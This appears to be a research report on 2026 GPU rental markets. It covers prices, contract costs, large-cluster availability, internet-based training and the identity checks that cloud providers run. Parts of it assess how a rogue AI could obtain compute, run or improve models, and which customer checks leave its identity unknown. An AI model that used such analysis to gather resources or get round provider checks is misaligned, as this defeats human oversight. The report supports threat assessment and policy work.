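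The type of seller makes a bigger difference. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, reports on-demand H100 prices of $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers, based on providers' price pages in September 2026. Including or excluding hyperscalers can therefore change a price index more than a year of market changes does.

| Index | What it samples |
|---|---|
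| Silicon Data | Hourly on-demand rentals at neoclouds, without hyperscalers |
| Ornn | Spot prices, from completed trades only |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Listed prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, with hyperscalers weighted most heavily; contract surveys as well for the H100 |
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers |
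| AIMultiple | Posted prices at 69 providers |

The description of Silicon Data's index comes from CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, and the description of Ornn's comes from ICE (2026). CME Group and ICE run financial exchanges and planned futures contracts based on these indices. Akash Network, which sells GPU time itself, reproduces AIMultiple's median prices for August 2026: $3.38 for the H100, $4.47 for the H200, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300.

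Silicon Data and Ornn should differ most on the chips in shortest supply. When a chip sells out, its on-demand price may not move for weeks because providers seldom change it, while buyers competing for the few machines left push up spot prices. For example, the B200 was $3.68 an hour on SemiAnalysis' composite index in April 2026, around the time Amazon customers were paying $14 on spot. The H100 is easier to find in many places, so its price varies less between measures.

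Two clusters of the same chip can also differ in value. The Next Web points out that networking and configuration affect how much work the GPUs do, a difference that an index of hourly prices doesn't capture. Silicon Data sells a performance test meant to correct for this.

In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the US futures regulator, the CFTC, gives its preliminary understanding that private agreements between two parties account for most of the economic value in the compute market. Index publishers cannot see these deals directly. The CFTC also notes that providers themselves set the posted rates behind some indices, and it asks what would stop a provider from moving an index by changing its own prices. This question has become more pressing since exchanges began preparing to list futures based on these indices. CME Group's *Initial Listing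 of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set 5 October as the first trading day for futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices. CME Group also owns a stake in Silicon Data, as do several trading firms that are likely to use the contracts.

Futures settle in cash, so they do not help anyone get compute. A buyer whose contract rises in value receives money but still has to find a provider with free GPUs.

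### Did lenders push rents up?

A shortage of credit may also have raised rents. If lenders refuse a neocloud or charge too much interest, it orders fewer chips, and customers compete for the clusters already running. Rents then rise even if demand stays the same.

Credit tightened in the autumn of 2026. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates and that investors were growing more sceptical. By late October, neoclouds could not readily sell high-yield bonds, the usual form of long-term borrowing for companies with weaker credit, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Instead, they were taking short-term loans secured by their hardware. The neocloud Nebius, for example, took a 364-day loan from Citi. Blackwell rents rose steeply in the same weeks.

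The argument does not fit the earlier surge, though, because the H100's one-year price made most of its rise by March, months before these reports. Operators did hold back new clusters that winter, but SemiAnalysis blames the cost of servers, which reduced the return on a cluster whoever was paying for it. New supply was also growing quickly. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would reach 16.3 million in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025.

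Lenders also kept financing clusters whose customers they trusted. On 1 October, Lambda closed a $1.0 billion loan to buy GPU servers, and Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026). The money is for three installations that two customers with investment-grade ratings have already committed to rent.

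Demand and hardware costs therefore explain the surge of early 2026 better than credit does. Tighter lending may have added to the autumn rise in Blackwell rents, but the only evidence is that the two happened together. Renewed lending cannot explain much of the November fall, because a new loan takes months to turn into working GPUs, and the B300's price started falling in mid-October, while the bond market was still closed.

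Tight credit changes who gets the GPUs, whatever its effect on prices. A neocloud that can borrow only against contracts with customers who have high credit ratings will build for those customers first. A customer with cash but no rating is left with capacity that no loan depends on, mostly older chips and short rentals. When rents fall, sellers have more reason to accept such a customer, but they also lose more if the customer disappears, because they would have to rent the GPUs out again at a lower price.

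### The bill for 1,024 GPUs

Suppose a buyer wants 1,024 H100s, or 128 servers with eight GPUs each, for a year on a take-or-pay contract. A year has 8,760 hours. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 and with a 25% deposit, the sum is:

cash due at signing = 1,024 × 8,760 × $2.35 × 0.25 ≈ $5.3 million

The whole contract costs $21.1 million, so the buyer still owes $15.8 million after paying the deposit. For the same GPUs on demand, it owes nothing at signing and pays as it goes. CME Group counts a month as 730 hours, which gives:

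one month on demand = 1,024 × 730 × $2.74 ≈ $2.0 million

The month costs $2.6 million at the advertised median of $3.53 per GPU-hour, and $7.5 million at the average on-demand price that *Spotlight* found at three hyperscalers. One month at a hyperscaler would cost more than the deposit a neocloud would ask for a year's rental.

| Purchase | Price per GPU-hour | Due at signing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
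| 1,024 H100s, one year, take-or-pay | $2.35 | $5.3 million | $21.1 million |
| 1,024 H100s, one month on demand, neocloud | $2.74–3.53 | nothing | $2.0–2.6 million |
| 1,024 H100s, one month on demand, hyperscaler | $10.08 | nothing | $7.5 million |
| 1,024 B300s, one year, take-or-pay | $10 (assumed) | $22.4 million | $89.7 million |
| 1,024 B300s, one month on demand | $10.85 | nothing | $8.1 million |

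The one-year contract is cheaper than renting on demand if the buyer needs the GPUs for more than about eight months at advertised on-demand prices, or ten months at the prices of completed rentals. A buyer who uses them for one month but must pay for the full year spends $28 for each hour used. The contract price dates from March and the on-demand prices from October. If the contract price has risen by 10% since March, the deposit rises by about half a million dollars. The B300 contract price is an assumption, taken from the low end of SpaceX's new rates for small clusters.

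The on-demand rows also assume that some provider has 1,024 GPUs free at once, and finding one is much harder than paying the price. None of the totals include storage or extra networking.

### The rent on an AI agent

A buyer who only wants to keep a model running needs far fewer GPUs. Eight B300s can hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, and at $10.85 an hour each they cost about $63,000 a month. With short prompts they can serve 64 agents, at about $990 a month per agent. That rises to about $3,300 if each agent reads 50 tokens for every one it writes. The smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next fits on two H100s, which several agents can share. At the late-November price of $2.95 an hour each, the two cost about $4,300 a month.

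The newest chips can be worth their higher hourly price. The GB300 runs Kimi K3 so much faster than the H200 that a renter could pay several times the H200's rent and still get much cheaper tokens. For a small model that runs well on older hardware, the H100 is probably the better value.

At these prices, the 10,000 H100s in METR's threshold cost about $21.5 million a month. Renting B300s for 100,000 Kimi agents would cost between $99 million and $333 million a month, depending on how much each agent reads. A single small copy costs a few thousand dollars a month and needs no deposit or lender's approval.

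## How soon can a large connected cluster be rented?

In early December 2026, a buyer with enough money could reserve 20,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for February 2027, a wait of about two months. For most of the year, nearly all new capacity had gone to the largest AI companies on contracts of up to five years. Small clusters became cheaper in November, while large clusters with fast links kept getting more expensive, according to Elon Musk. Training over the ordinary internet doesn't require a connected cluster, but the largest known such run used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

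### Why one training run needs fast links

Training happens in steps. In each step, every GPU processes its share of a batch of text and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's weights. The GPUs then combine their gradients so that they all begin the next step with the same weights. They update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. If the model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs that hold its different parts also exchange intermediate results within each step.

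The time for one exchange of gradients is roughly:

exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ link speed

The factor of 2 is there because each machine sends its gradients and receives the combined result. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the time this takes for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At 32 bits per number, one exchange takes about eight days. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

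To finish in 90 days, the same run must complete each step in 33 seconds. If the exchange can take a tenth of that time, the links must carry about 13 terabits a second, more than 200,000 times the speed of the home connection. Data centres reach such speeds by spreading each copy of the model across many GPUs, each with its own fast link.

Slow links also raise the bill, because the renter pays for GPUs even when they are idle. Suppose each step takes 30 seconds of computing and 3 seconds of exchange, so the GPUs wait 9% of the time. If the links were ten times slower, the GPUs would wait half the time. If the links were a hundred times slower, the GPUs would wait 91% of the time, and the run would cost ten times as much as it did at the original speed. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet bandwidth at 100 to 1,000 times lower than a data centre's. Pluralis develops training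 over the internet, so it has no reason to exaggerate the gap.

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) measured how much slow links delay training. The experiment split texts of 132,000 tokens across eight GPUs, which had to share intermediate results. Training was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit internet links than over 100-gigabit links, and a full run over the slow links would have taken more than 150 days. Compressing the traffic made the slow links perform almost as well as the fast ones. But the model had only 800 million parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 3,500 times larger.

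Distance can make GPUs hard to link even when one company owns them all. SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to two other campuses more than ten miles away, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The latency was too high, the network equipment was ageing, and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic instead of using it for Grok.

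Better software can make up for some of this. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. Engineers had considered this unworkable, partly because of the links between the chips. Those machines are still far better connected than servers on the open internet. Large companies may also spread one run over several sites linked by dedicated fibre. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first.

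### Availability by size

Larger clusters usually come with longer contracts. According to SemiAnalysis, rentals of less than three months often use whatever capacity a provider has left over, although some companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in short rentals.

In early 2026, even a single server with eight GPUs was hard to find. Customers who had on-demand GPUs kept them despite price rises, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single servers. When SemiAnalysis searched for 64 GPUs, most providers had no H100s or H200s coming off contract. Existing customers were renewing their contracts, in some cases until 2028, at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

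In April, new Blackwell clusters had lead times into June or July, but customers had already booked everything due before August or September, so a new buyer faced a wait of at least four or five months. The shortage lasted into September, when *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis' rating of GPU clouds, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). It tracked 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition, but having more companies to ask did not improve a buyer's chance of finding available GPUs.

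| GPUs | Early 2026 | Late November and early December 2026 | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | On demand sold out; some large neoclouds no longer sold single servers | Prices falling | On demand or spot, if any are free |
| 64 | Half of providers sold out | Prices falling, unless the buyer needs fast links | A few months to three years |
| 1,024 | New capacity booked until August or September | Too few available, even above November prices | One to three years |
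| 10,000 or more | Mostly committed to AI laboratories | About 20,000 GB300s on offer from February 2027 | Four or five years; one to three for some new capacity |

Some providers rent out connected clusters for short periods. A capacity block is a cluster that a customer reserves for fixed dates and pays for in advance. When Amazon launched its version in October 2023, customers could book up to 512 GPUs for one to 14 days, as much as eight weeks ahead. In an auction-style market such as San Francisco Compute's, buyers bid for blocks of GPU time and can resell hours they no longer need.

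These products suit a buyer with cash but no credit history. They do not increase the supply of GPUs, so in a shortage the blocks sell out or become expensive. They are also much smaller than a frontier training run. The largest block at Amazon's launch was 172,000 GPU-hours, about a two-thousandth of Grok 4's final run, though that is plenty for fine-tuning an adapter.

### Why short rentals dried up

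The market for rentals shorter than three years nearly stopped for most of 2026. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), SemiAnalysis says this happened because large AI laboratories and hyperscalers used their easier access to credit to lock up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. So few short deals took place that their prices became a poor guide to the market.

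A neocloud can earn as much from a few of these large contracts as from dozens of small ones, with less sales work, and can match the length of its loans to that of the contracts. The laboratories get a large amount of compute at once and can influence the design of the cluster, including its storage and networking.

The laboratories also reduced the supply of older chips for smaller customers. SemiAnalysis found that they were renting on shorter contracts too, to expand their existing clusters, and were renewing their H100 and H200 leases. Those chips would otherwise have gone back on the market.

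Long contracts keep GPUs off the rental market for years. If all contracts ran for five years, only a fifth of the stock would come up for rent each year on average, compared with all of it under one-year contracts. Chips first leased in 2026 on a five-year contract do not return until 2031. Short-term buyers therefore depend heavily on new capacity that nobody has reserved, and in 2026 there was almost none.

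### The November loosening

In November 2026, contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% from the month before. 凤凰网 reports that, for most contract lengths, this was the first monthly fall SemiAnalysis had recorded. SemiAnalysis thinks more deals were taking place again and the market was settling on a realistic price, and it does not read the fall as a sign of weaker demand.

Three new sources of supply caused the change. Nvidia is working with Firmus, Zankore, SharonAI, GMI and other partners to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent it on short terms, expecting to find customers once the capacity exists. The new BIS rule on remote access freed about 300 megawatts that overseas customers had been renting, and the owners are looking for new customers.

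At SemiAnalysis' ratio of about 480 GB300s per megawatt, the Nvidia programme would hold roughly 290,000 chips and SpaceX's 3 gigawatts about 1.4 million. The 300 megawatts freed by the rule would hold about 144,000, though some of that space probably contains older chips. Much of this supply will not arrive until 2027.

Two articles in The Information describe the same loosening. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden excess of supply in the last weeks of November, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some of the new supply comes from AI companies themselves.

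Buyers could now negotiate to rent 20,000 GB300s from February 2027. At an assumed $10 per GPU-hour, a year's rental would cost about $1.75 billion, with about $440 million due at signing if the seller asked for the usual 25% deposit. If each GB300 did the work of 2.5 H100s and all 20,000 were on one network, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take the whole cluster about nine and a half months. However, the seller could split an order that large between sites.

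### Two markets

On 28 November, Musk said that clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them by a lot. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he also said that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising. After SemiAnalysis published its November prices, Musk repeated the point and specified that the cheaper clusters were those whose users did not need high-speed networking.

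Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, said companies could not get enough systems of at least 1,024 GPUs even when they offered more than November prices, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). His threshold is lower than Musk's 5,000, but the two are compatible if the network is the deciding factor. A cluster of 2,000 GPUs would be cheap for a user running many separate copies of a model, and expensive for a user training a single model on all of them.

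Both have an interest in the claim. SpaceX rents out some of the largest clusters in the world, and Baker has invested in the company that makes the chips. The main rental indices list prices by type of chip, so they don't show whether prices differ by cluster size. SemiAnalysis' finding that buyers could bargain over 20,000 GB300s is also hard to reconcile with steeply rising rents for large clusters. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a cluster that is running today is worth more to many buyers than one that starts in February.

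SpaceX's behaviour lends some support to Musk's account. Its November price cut was for small Blackwell clusters. It is also looking to rent GB300s from others to run Grok, so that the part of Colossus 2 it has not rented out can be used only for training. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX would consider only chips that are already running, from suppliers with good software support and physical security.

This split would make survival easier and training harder for a rogue AI, because only training needs a connected cluster. The main way around this would be a training method that does not need fast links.

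### Training over the internet

Engineers can cut the traffic between machines by letting each one train alone for longer and by sending less data when they do synchronise. Douillard and colleagues introduced a widely used version, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers and paid hosts trained over the internet, used a later version called SparseLoCo. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a process that repeats the following steps:

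1. Each participant, or peer, starts with the same full copy of the model and takes its own portion of the training text.
2. The peer trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its proposed update to the model.
4. It compresses the update by keeping only the 64 largest numbers in every block of 4,096. It stores the rest locally and adds most of that remainder to its next update, so the information is delayed instead of lost.
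5. It uploads the compressed update. A validator, which scores the peers' work, picks up to 20 updates, and every peer downloads them, averages them and applies the average to its copy.

Lidin and colleagues report that the compression in step 4 shrinks the update 146-fold. Only one number in 64 survives, and it takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position in the block. The peer therefore sends 14 bits in place of the 2,048 bits that 64 numbers would take at 32 bits each.

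The reported average pause was 70 seconds for each 20-minute round of computing, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the reported connection speeds. A compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at the stated limit of 500 megabits a second takes about ten minutes. The peers may have had faster connections than that. If they did not, the GPUs would have been computing only about two-thirds of the time, which is slow but still workable.

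The requirements also rule out most volunteers. Each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, and a server with eight costs about $76 an hour to rent at late-November prices. At least 70 different peers took part over the run, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round.

On a standard test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. In *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark compares it to a model that users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

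The table estimates the compute of the largest runs at six operations per parameter for each token of text.

| Run | Trained | Parameters | Text, in tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's run was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times |
| Consilience | Over the internet, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
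| Covenant-72B | Over the internet, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,050 times |
| Grok 4 | In data centres, 2025 | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes a plan for a much larger run on the same network. Because the run was only planned and BlockEden.xyz sells services to blockchain projects, Covenant-72B remains the best evidence of what the method can do.

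### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI concludes that slow connections probably won't stop internet training from reaching frontier scale. It estimates that stronger compression than the fairly mild kind used for INTELLECT-1 would allow a model eight times larger. Developers normally increase the training text in proportion to the model, so the compute would rise 64-fold. Sending updates while the GPUs keep working could double the model's size again and raise the compute another fourfold.

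Together these steps would bring a run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still about 33 times less than Grok 4's. Covenant-72B is a partial test of the argument. It was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute.

Adding machines also makes the training less efficient, because the peers' copies of the model diverge when they train separately. Going from one peer to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates from much smaller experiments to 10,000 peers and estimates a penalty equal to a sixfold cut in compute.

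For the same reason, Epoch AI sees the number of GPUs as the real limit. At Covenant-72B's pace, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 18,000 servers with eight B200s each for roughly 80 days. With a sixfold penalty, it would need more than 100,000 servers, or about 850,000 GPUs. The organiser would have to attract or rent that many GPUs while the largest companies competed for the same chips.

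Epoch AI used two comparisons to judge how many machines such a project could gather. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest of its kind, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger.

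The compute used in training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030. The Bitcoin comparison is more generous, because Bitcoin pays its participants directly. A training project would have to find money or tokens to do the same.

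Training over the internet weakens some forms of oversight, even for models well short of the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large single-site clusters are easy to detect and belong to few companies, which makes them convenient to regulate. Epoch AI adds that training over the internet sets a lower limit on the size of model that such regulation can reach.

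A rogue AI would gain little by repeating the Covenant-72B training run. Renting the GPUs would have cost about $2.5 million at late-November prices, and the resulting model is far weaker than open-weight models that anyone can download for free. Improving one of those models is a more plausible use of scattered GPUs, because the machines that generate attempts for reinforcement learning barely need to communicate with each other. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights. For INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also used reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect went back to centralised hardware.

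## What must a new customer show before a provider hands over GPUs?

At the largest clouds, a new customer can open an account with a payment card and a phone number, but often can't rent any top GPUs without requesting access, which the provider can refuse. Neoclouds that sell by contract check the company and its credit, and some sellers also ask who owns it. Self-service neoclouds and marketplaces mainly ask for payment in advance. Most of these checks protect the provider against unpaid bills, surges in demand or breaches of export law, and few reveal who is directing the customer's work.

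### Opening an account at a hyperscaler

According to the sign-up steps Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes, a new customer enters an email address, chooses a personal or business account, gives contact details, accepts the customer agreement, adds a payment method and confirms a billing address. AWS then sends a code to the customer's phone, sometimes along with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle intended to tell people from software. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

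AWS tests the customer's card by placing a small hold on it, and the billing address must match the one the customer's bank has on file. AWS says it uses the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account. Customers with an Indian address must also enter the card's security code and pay 2 rupees, which AWS refunds.

These steps show that the card works, that the applicant knows the address attached to it and that they can answer a particular phone. This makes it harder to open an account with only a stolen card number, but it does not prove that the applicant is the cardholder. An applicant for a business account gives the company's contact details, but the published steps include no question about who owns the company.

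### Quotas that start at zero

A new account can rent ordinary machines straight away, within limits. AWS measures its quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs), the units into which it divides a server's ordinary processors, and applies them separately in each region. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a default of 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for the P and G families, which carry GPUs. Machines with Amazon's own AI chips also start at zero.

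One AWS server with eight H100s uses 192 vCPUs, so a customer who wanted 1,024 H100s would need a quota of 24,576 vCPUs. Customers who pay in advance still need a quota. AWS Fundamentals, an independent site that copies AWS's quota list, gives a default of zero for prepaid capacity blocks of P5en servers, which contain H200s.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, works similarly. Customers of its machine-learning service get between 24 and 300 processor cores in each region, depending on their subscription, but GPUs "default to zero cores", according to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* explains that a customer needs two permissions, one for a particular GPU model in a particular region and one for GPUs of all kinds in all regions.

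Credit risk is one likely reason quotas start at zero. Hyperscalers usually let customers use machines first and pay afterwards. Eight H100s cost about $59,000 a month at $10.08 per GPU-hour, the average price *Spotlight* found at three hyperscalers, and a small hold on a card cannot guarantee payment of a bill that size. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* describes a quota as "a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee".

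Google says it also uses quotas to protect its other users from unforeseen spikes in demand. Quotas limit hoarding too. At AWS, reserved capacity counts towards a customer's quota even if the customer never uses it, so nobody can hold more idle machines than their quota allows.

### The request and its review

A customer who wants GPUs files a request for a higher quota. AWS support staff may approve, partly approve or deny it, and an increase can take a couple of days. New or little-used accounts may start with less than the published default. Saturn Cloud's *GPU Cloud Comparison Report* puts the wait for H100 quota at AWS at days to weeks, often after the customer explains in a support ticket what the GPUs are for. Saturn Cloud sells software that runs on both neoclouds and hyperscalers, and its comparison favours neoclouds.

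Providers can refuse even tiny requests. *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user's request for a single GPU to fine-tune a Korean speech model, at an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month. Billing was active, but the quota was zero and the system rejected the request automatically. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, another forum user, miend, reported automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff said they could not help because the project was personal and did not belong to an organisation.

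People who get their GPUs have little reason to post about it, so these threads cannot show how often Google refuses. Its reasons are also unclear. Google told the speech-model user only that it could not grant the quota "at this moment", which could reflect a shortage of GPUs as easily as doubts about the customer.

A review lets the provider learn the customer's stated purpose and compare it with the account's record. But a customer can invent a plausible project, such as fine-tuning a speech model, that looks the same on a form as a real one. The published instructions do not specify what evidence a reviewer wants or what would lead to a refusal, so an outsider cannot tell whether the review would pick out suspicious customers or only unprofitable ones.

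Approval does not guarantee GPUs. Google warns that a region may run out even when a customer has quota left. For the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300, Google lists no standard quota, only quotas for committed use and for spot machines. A customer who wants one of these chips from Google must therefore either commit to a minimum amount or accept interruptions.

### How limits rise with history

Amazon automatically raises a customer's on-demand quotas as their usage grows, and Google says its quotas may grow in the same way. This probably doesn't help much in getting a first GPU, because an account with a GPU quota of zero has no GPU use to build on.

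Google Cloud extends trust to customers in stages. A forum adviser in *Can't create instances with GPUs* quoted rules that bar free-trial customers from adding GPUs to a virtual machine or requesting a higher quota. A full account starts as self-serve, and Google Cloud charges the customer's payment method automatically. A business may later switch to monthly invoices if it has been registered for at least a year, operates in a country where Google offers invoicing and expects to spend at least $40,000 a year. Google Cloud lists higher project and quota limits among the benefits of invoicing.

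Google Cloud's application form, *Apply for an Invoiced Billing Account*, requires past rather than expected spending of $3,500 a month for the last three months, or $40,000 over the past year. At $10.08 an hour, $3,500 pays for one H100 for about two weeks, so any serious GPU user would soon reach that monthly amount. The year of registration is harder to meet quickly, because spending more does not shorten it.

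Google Cloud also considers past use and any earlier penalties for abuse when it decides how many projects a customer may have. A long, clean record shows that somebody has paid the bills and that Google has not caught them breaking the rules. It is weaker evidence of who is using the account today, because a hijacked account keeps its old record and limits.

### Contracts with a neocloud

Some neoclouds sell only through their sales staff. Saturn Cloud puts CoreWeave in this group because CoreWeave's sales team must approve a customer's organisation before it gets access. Many of the seller's questions are commercial, because the seller and its lenders depend on future rent.

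A credit check can establish that a company exists, pays its debts and has assets that a court could seize, so it works well for screening out customers who would default. It doesn't show what the company will run on the GPUs or whether it will let somebody else use them. A company acting for a hidden client could have excellent credit.

Export law adds a different set of questions. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC* is a questionnaire for buyers of high-performance compute, and the company estimates that it takes about 15 minutes. Edgevana collects four kinds of information:

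- the legal entity, with its place of incorporation and registered address
- every beneficial owner who holds 25% or more
- the hardware the buyer wants, the data centre and the end use
- an authorised signer, who can legally certify the answers

Edgevana's staff review the form before clearing the buyer. The answers are directly relevant to export rules such as the BIS rule on remote access. The ownership question is less useful for finding out who is in charge, because buyers do not have to list shareholders below the threshold and a person can direct a company without owning any of it.

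### The end-user certificate

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use controlled goods and for what. Exporters have long used these certificates for weapons and sensitive equipment, and some cloud providers now ask for them before renting out advanced GPUs. Exoscale (2025), a European provider, publishes its full certificate, which covers chips including the B300.

The customer makes several promises by accepting it:

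- Its headquarters and parent companies are not in any country on three US export-control lists, and no ultimate beneficial owner with 50% or more is in one.
- Nobody will use the GPUs from those countries, or use a VPN or proxy to get around location blocks.
- It will screen its users, contractors and beneficial owners against sanctions lists and keep records of the screening.
- It will not use the GPUs for weapons of mass destruction, or for military purposes without the necessary licences.
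- It will not pass on its login details or resell access without Exoscale's written consent.

The customer accepts Exoscale's certificate by clicking "Read and Accept". Exoscale requires no handwritten signature, but it records the account, the name and email address of the person who clicked, the time and the version of the text. The certificate treated renting out such chips remotely as an export when it took effect on 1 December 2025, almost a year before the BIS rule on remote access.

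The click proves only that someone with access to the account made these promises. The agreement gives Exoscale the right to audit the customer's evidence, demand more certificates and suspend access if it has reason to suspect a violation. If regulators fine Exoscale because of the customer's breach, the customer has to cover the cost. The ban on sharing and resale also makes it harder for the real user to hide by renting through the customer.

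These terms give an established company strong reasons to answer truthfully, since it has money and a reputation to lose. They have much less effect on a customer nobody could find or sue. With such a customer, the certificate is useful to Exoscale mainly because it entitles Exoscale to cut off access without first proving a breach in court.

The two companies also set different ownership thresholds. A buyer in which one foreign investor holds 30% would have to name that investor to Edgevana, but that stake alone would not stop the buyer from accepting Exoscale's certificate. Edgevana's staff judge the facts they collect, while Exoscale lets customers judge their own ownership and acts if the answer is wrong. Edgevana's approach takes more staff time, which matters most for small orders.

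### Self-service neoclouds and marketplaces

Saturn Cloud classes 14 of the 17 neoclouds it compares as self-service, meaning customers can sign up without speaking to anyone, and two as sales-gated. The remaining provider offers self-service for inference but sends training customers to its sales staff. At least three of the 14 self-service providers also handle larger orders through sales.

A new customer typically creates an account, adds money and launches a machine. At Nebius, for example, a new customer who adds at least $25 can deploy up to 32 GPUs immediately. At $2.95 an hour for each H100, 32 of them cost about $94 an hour, so $25 pays for about 16 minutes.

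If the customer pays first and the machines stop when the balance runs out, the provider has little to lose and, unlike a hyperscaler setting a quota, little need to know whether the customer would pay a large bill. The 32-GPU limit still prevents one new account from taking a large share of the provider's GPUs. It would also rule out training a large model, though 32 H100s could hold a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

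Saturn Cloud's comparison of how customers get access does not cover identity checks, so a provider it lists as self-service may still screen payments, block sanctioned countries or ask for documents. The comparison is also undated, and parts of it look old. It lists Fluidstack as self-service, but Nanos and colleagues moved the company to "Unavailable" in their September 2026 ratings. In a shortage, a customer may sign up in five minutes and still find no GPUs to rent.

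One marketplace in Saturn Cloud's comparison has a minimum payment of $5 and charges by the second. It connects customers with more than 10,000 GPUs, whose owners range from individuals to data centres. Some companies are part neocloud and part marketplace. Runpod, for example, runs one service on machines in partner data centres and another on machines owned by outside hosts.

Prepayment also protects the hosts, since the site can collect the money before a job starts. Hosts have to rely on the site to know who the customer is. A host with a single server can't easily investigate, because it sees only one small job, while the site can see every machine an account has rented.

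### What each check establishes

Providers do not always explain why they introduced a check, so some of the purposes below are inferences from how the check works.

| Check | Where a customer meets it | What it mainly guards against | What it establishes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card hold and address match | Hyperscaler sign-up | Payment fraud | The card works and the applicant knows its billing address | Whether the applicant is the cardholder; who gave them the money |
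| Phone code | Hyperscaler sign-up | Bulk or fraudulent accounts | The applicant can receive calls or messages at a number | Who holds the phone |
| GPU quota of zero | Hyperscaler, after sign-up | Unpaid bills, demand spikes, hoarding | Nothing about the customer until they ask for more | – |
| Review of a quota request | Hyperscaler | Unpaid bills, hoarding, abuse | A stated purpose and an account history | Whether the purpose is true |
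| Invoicing requirements | Hyperscaler, after months of use | Unpaid bills | A registered business with a record of spending | Who controls the business |
| Prepaid balance | Self-service neocloud or marketplace | Unpaid bills | The customer has some money | Everything else about them |
| Credit check and deposit | Neocloud contract | Default on a long commitment | A company with assets and a payment record | What it will run; whether it will sublet |
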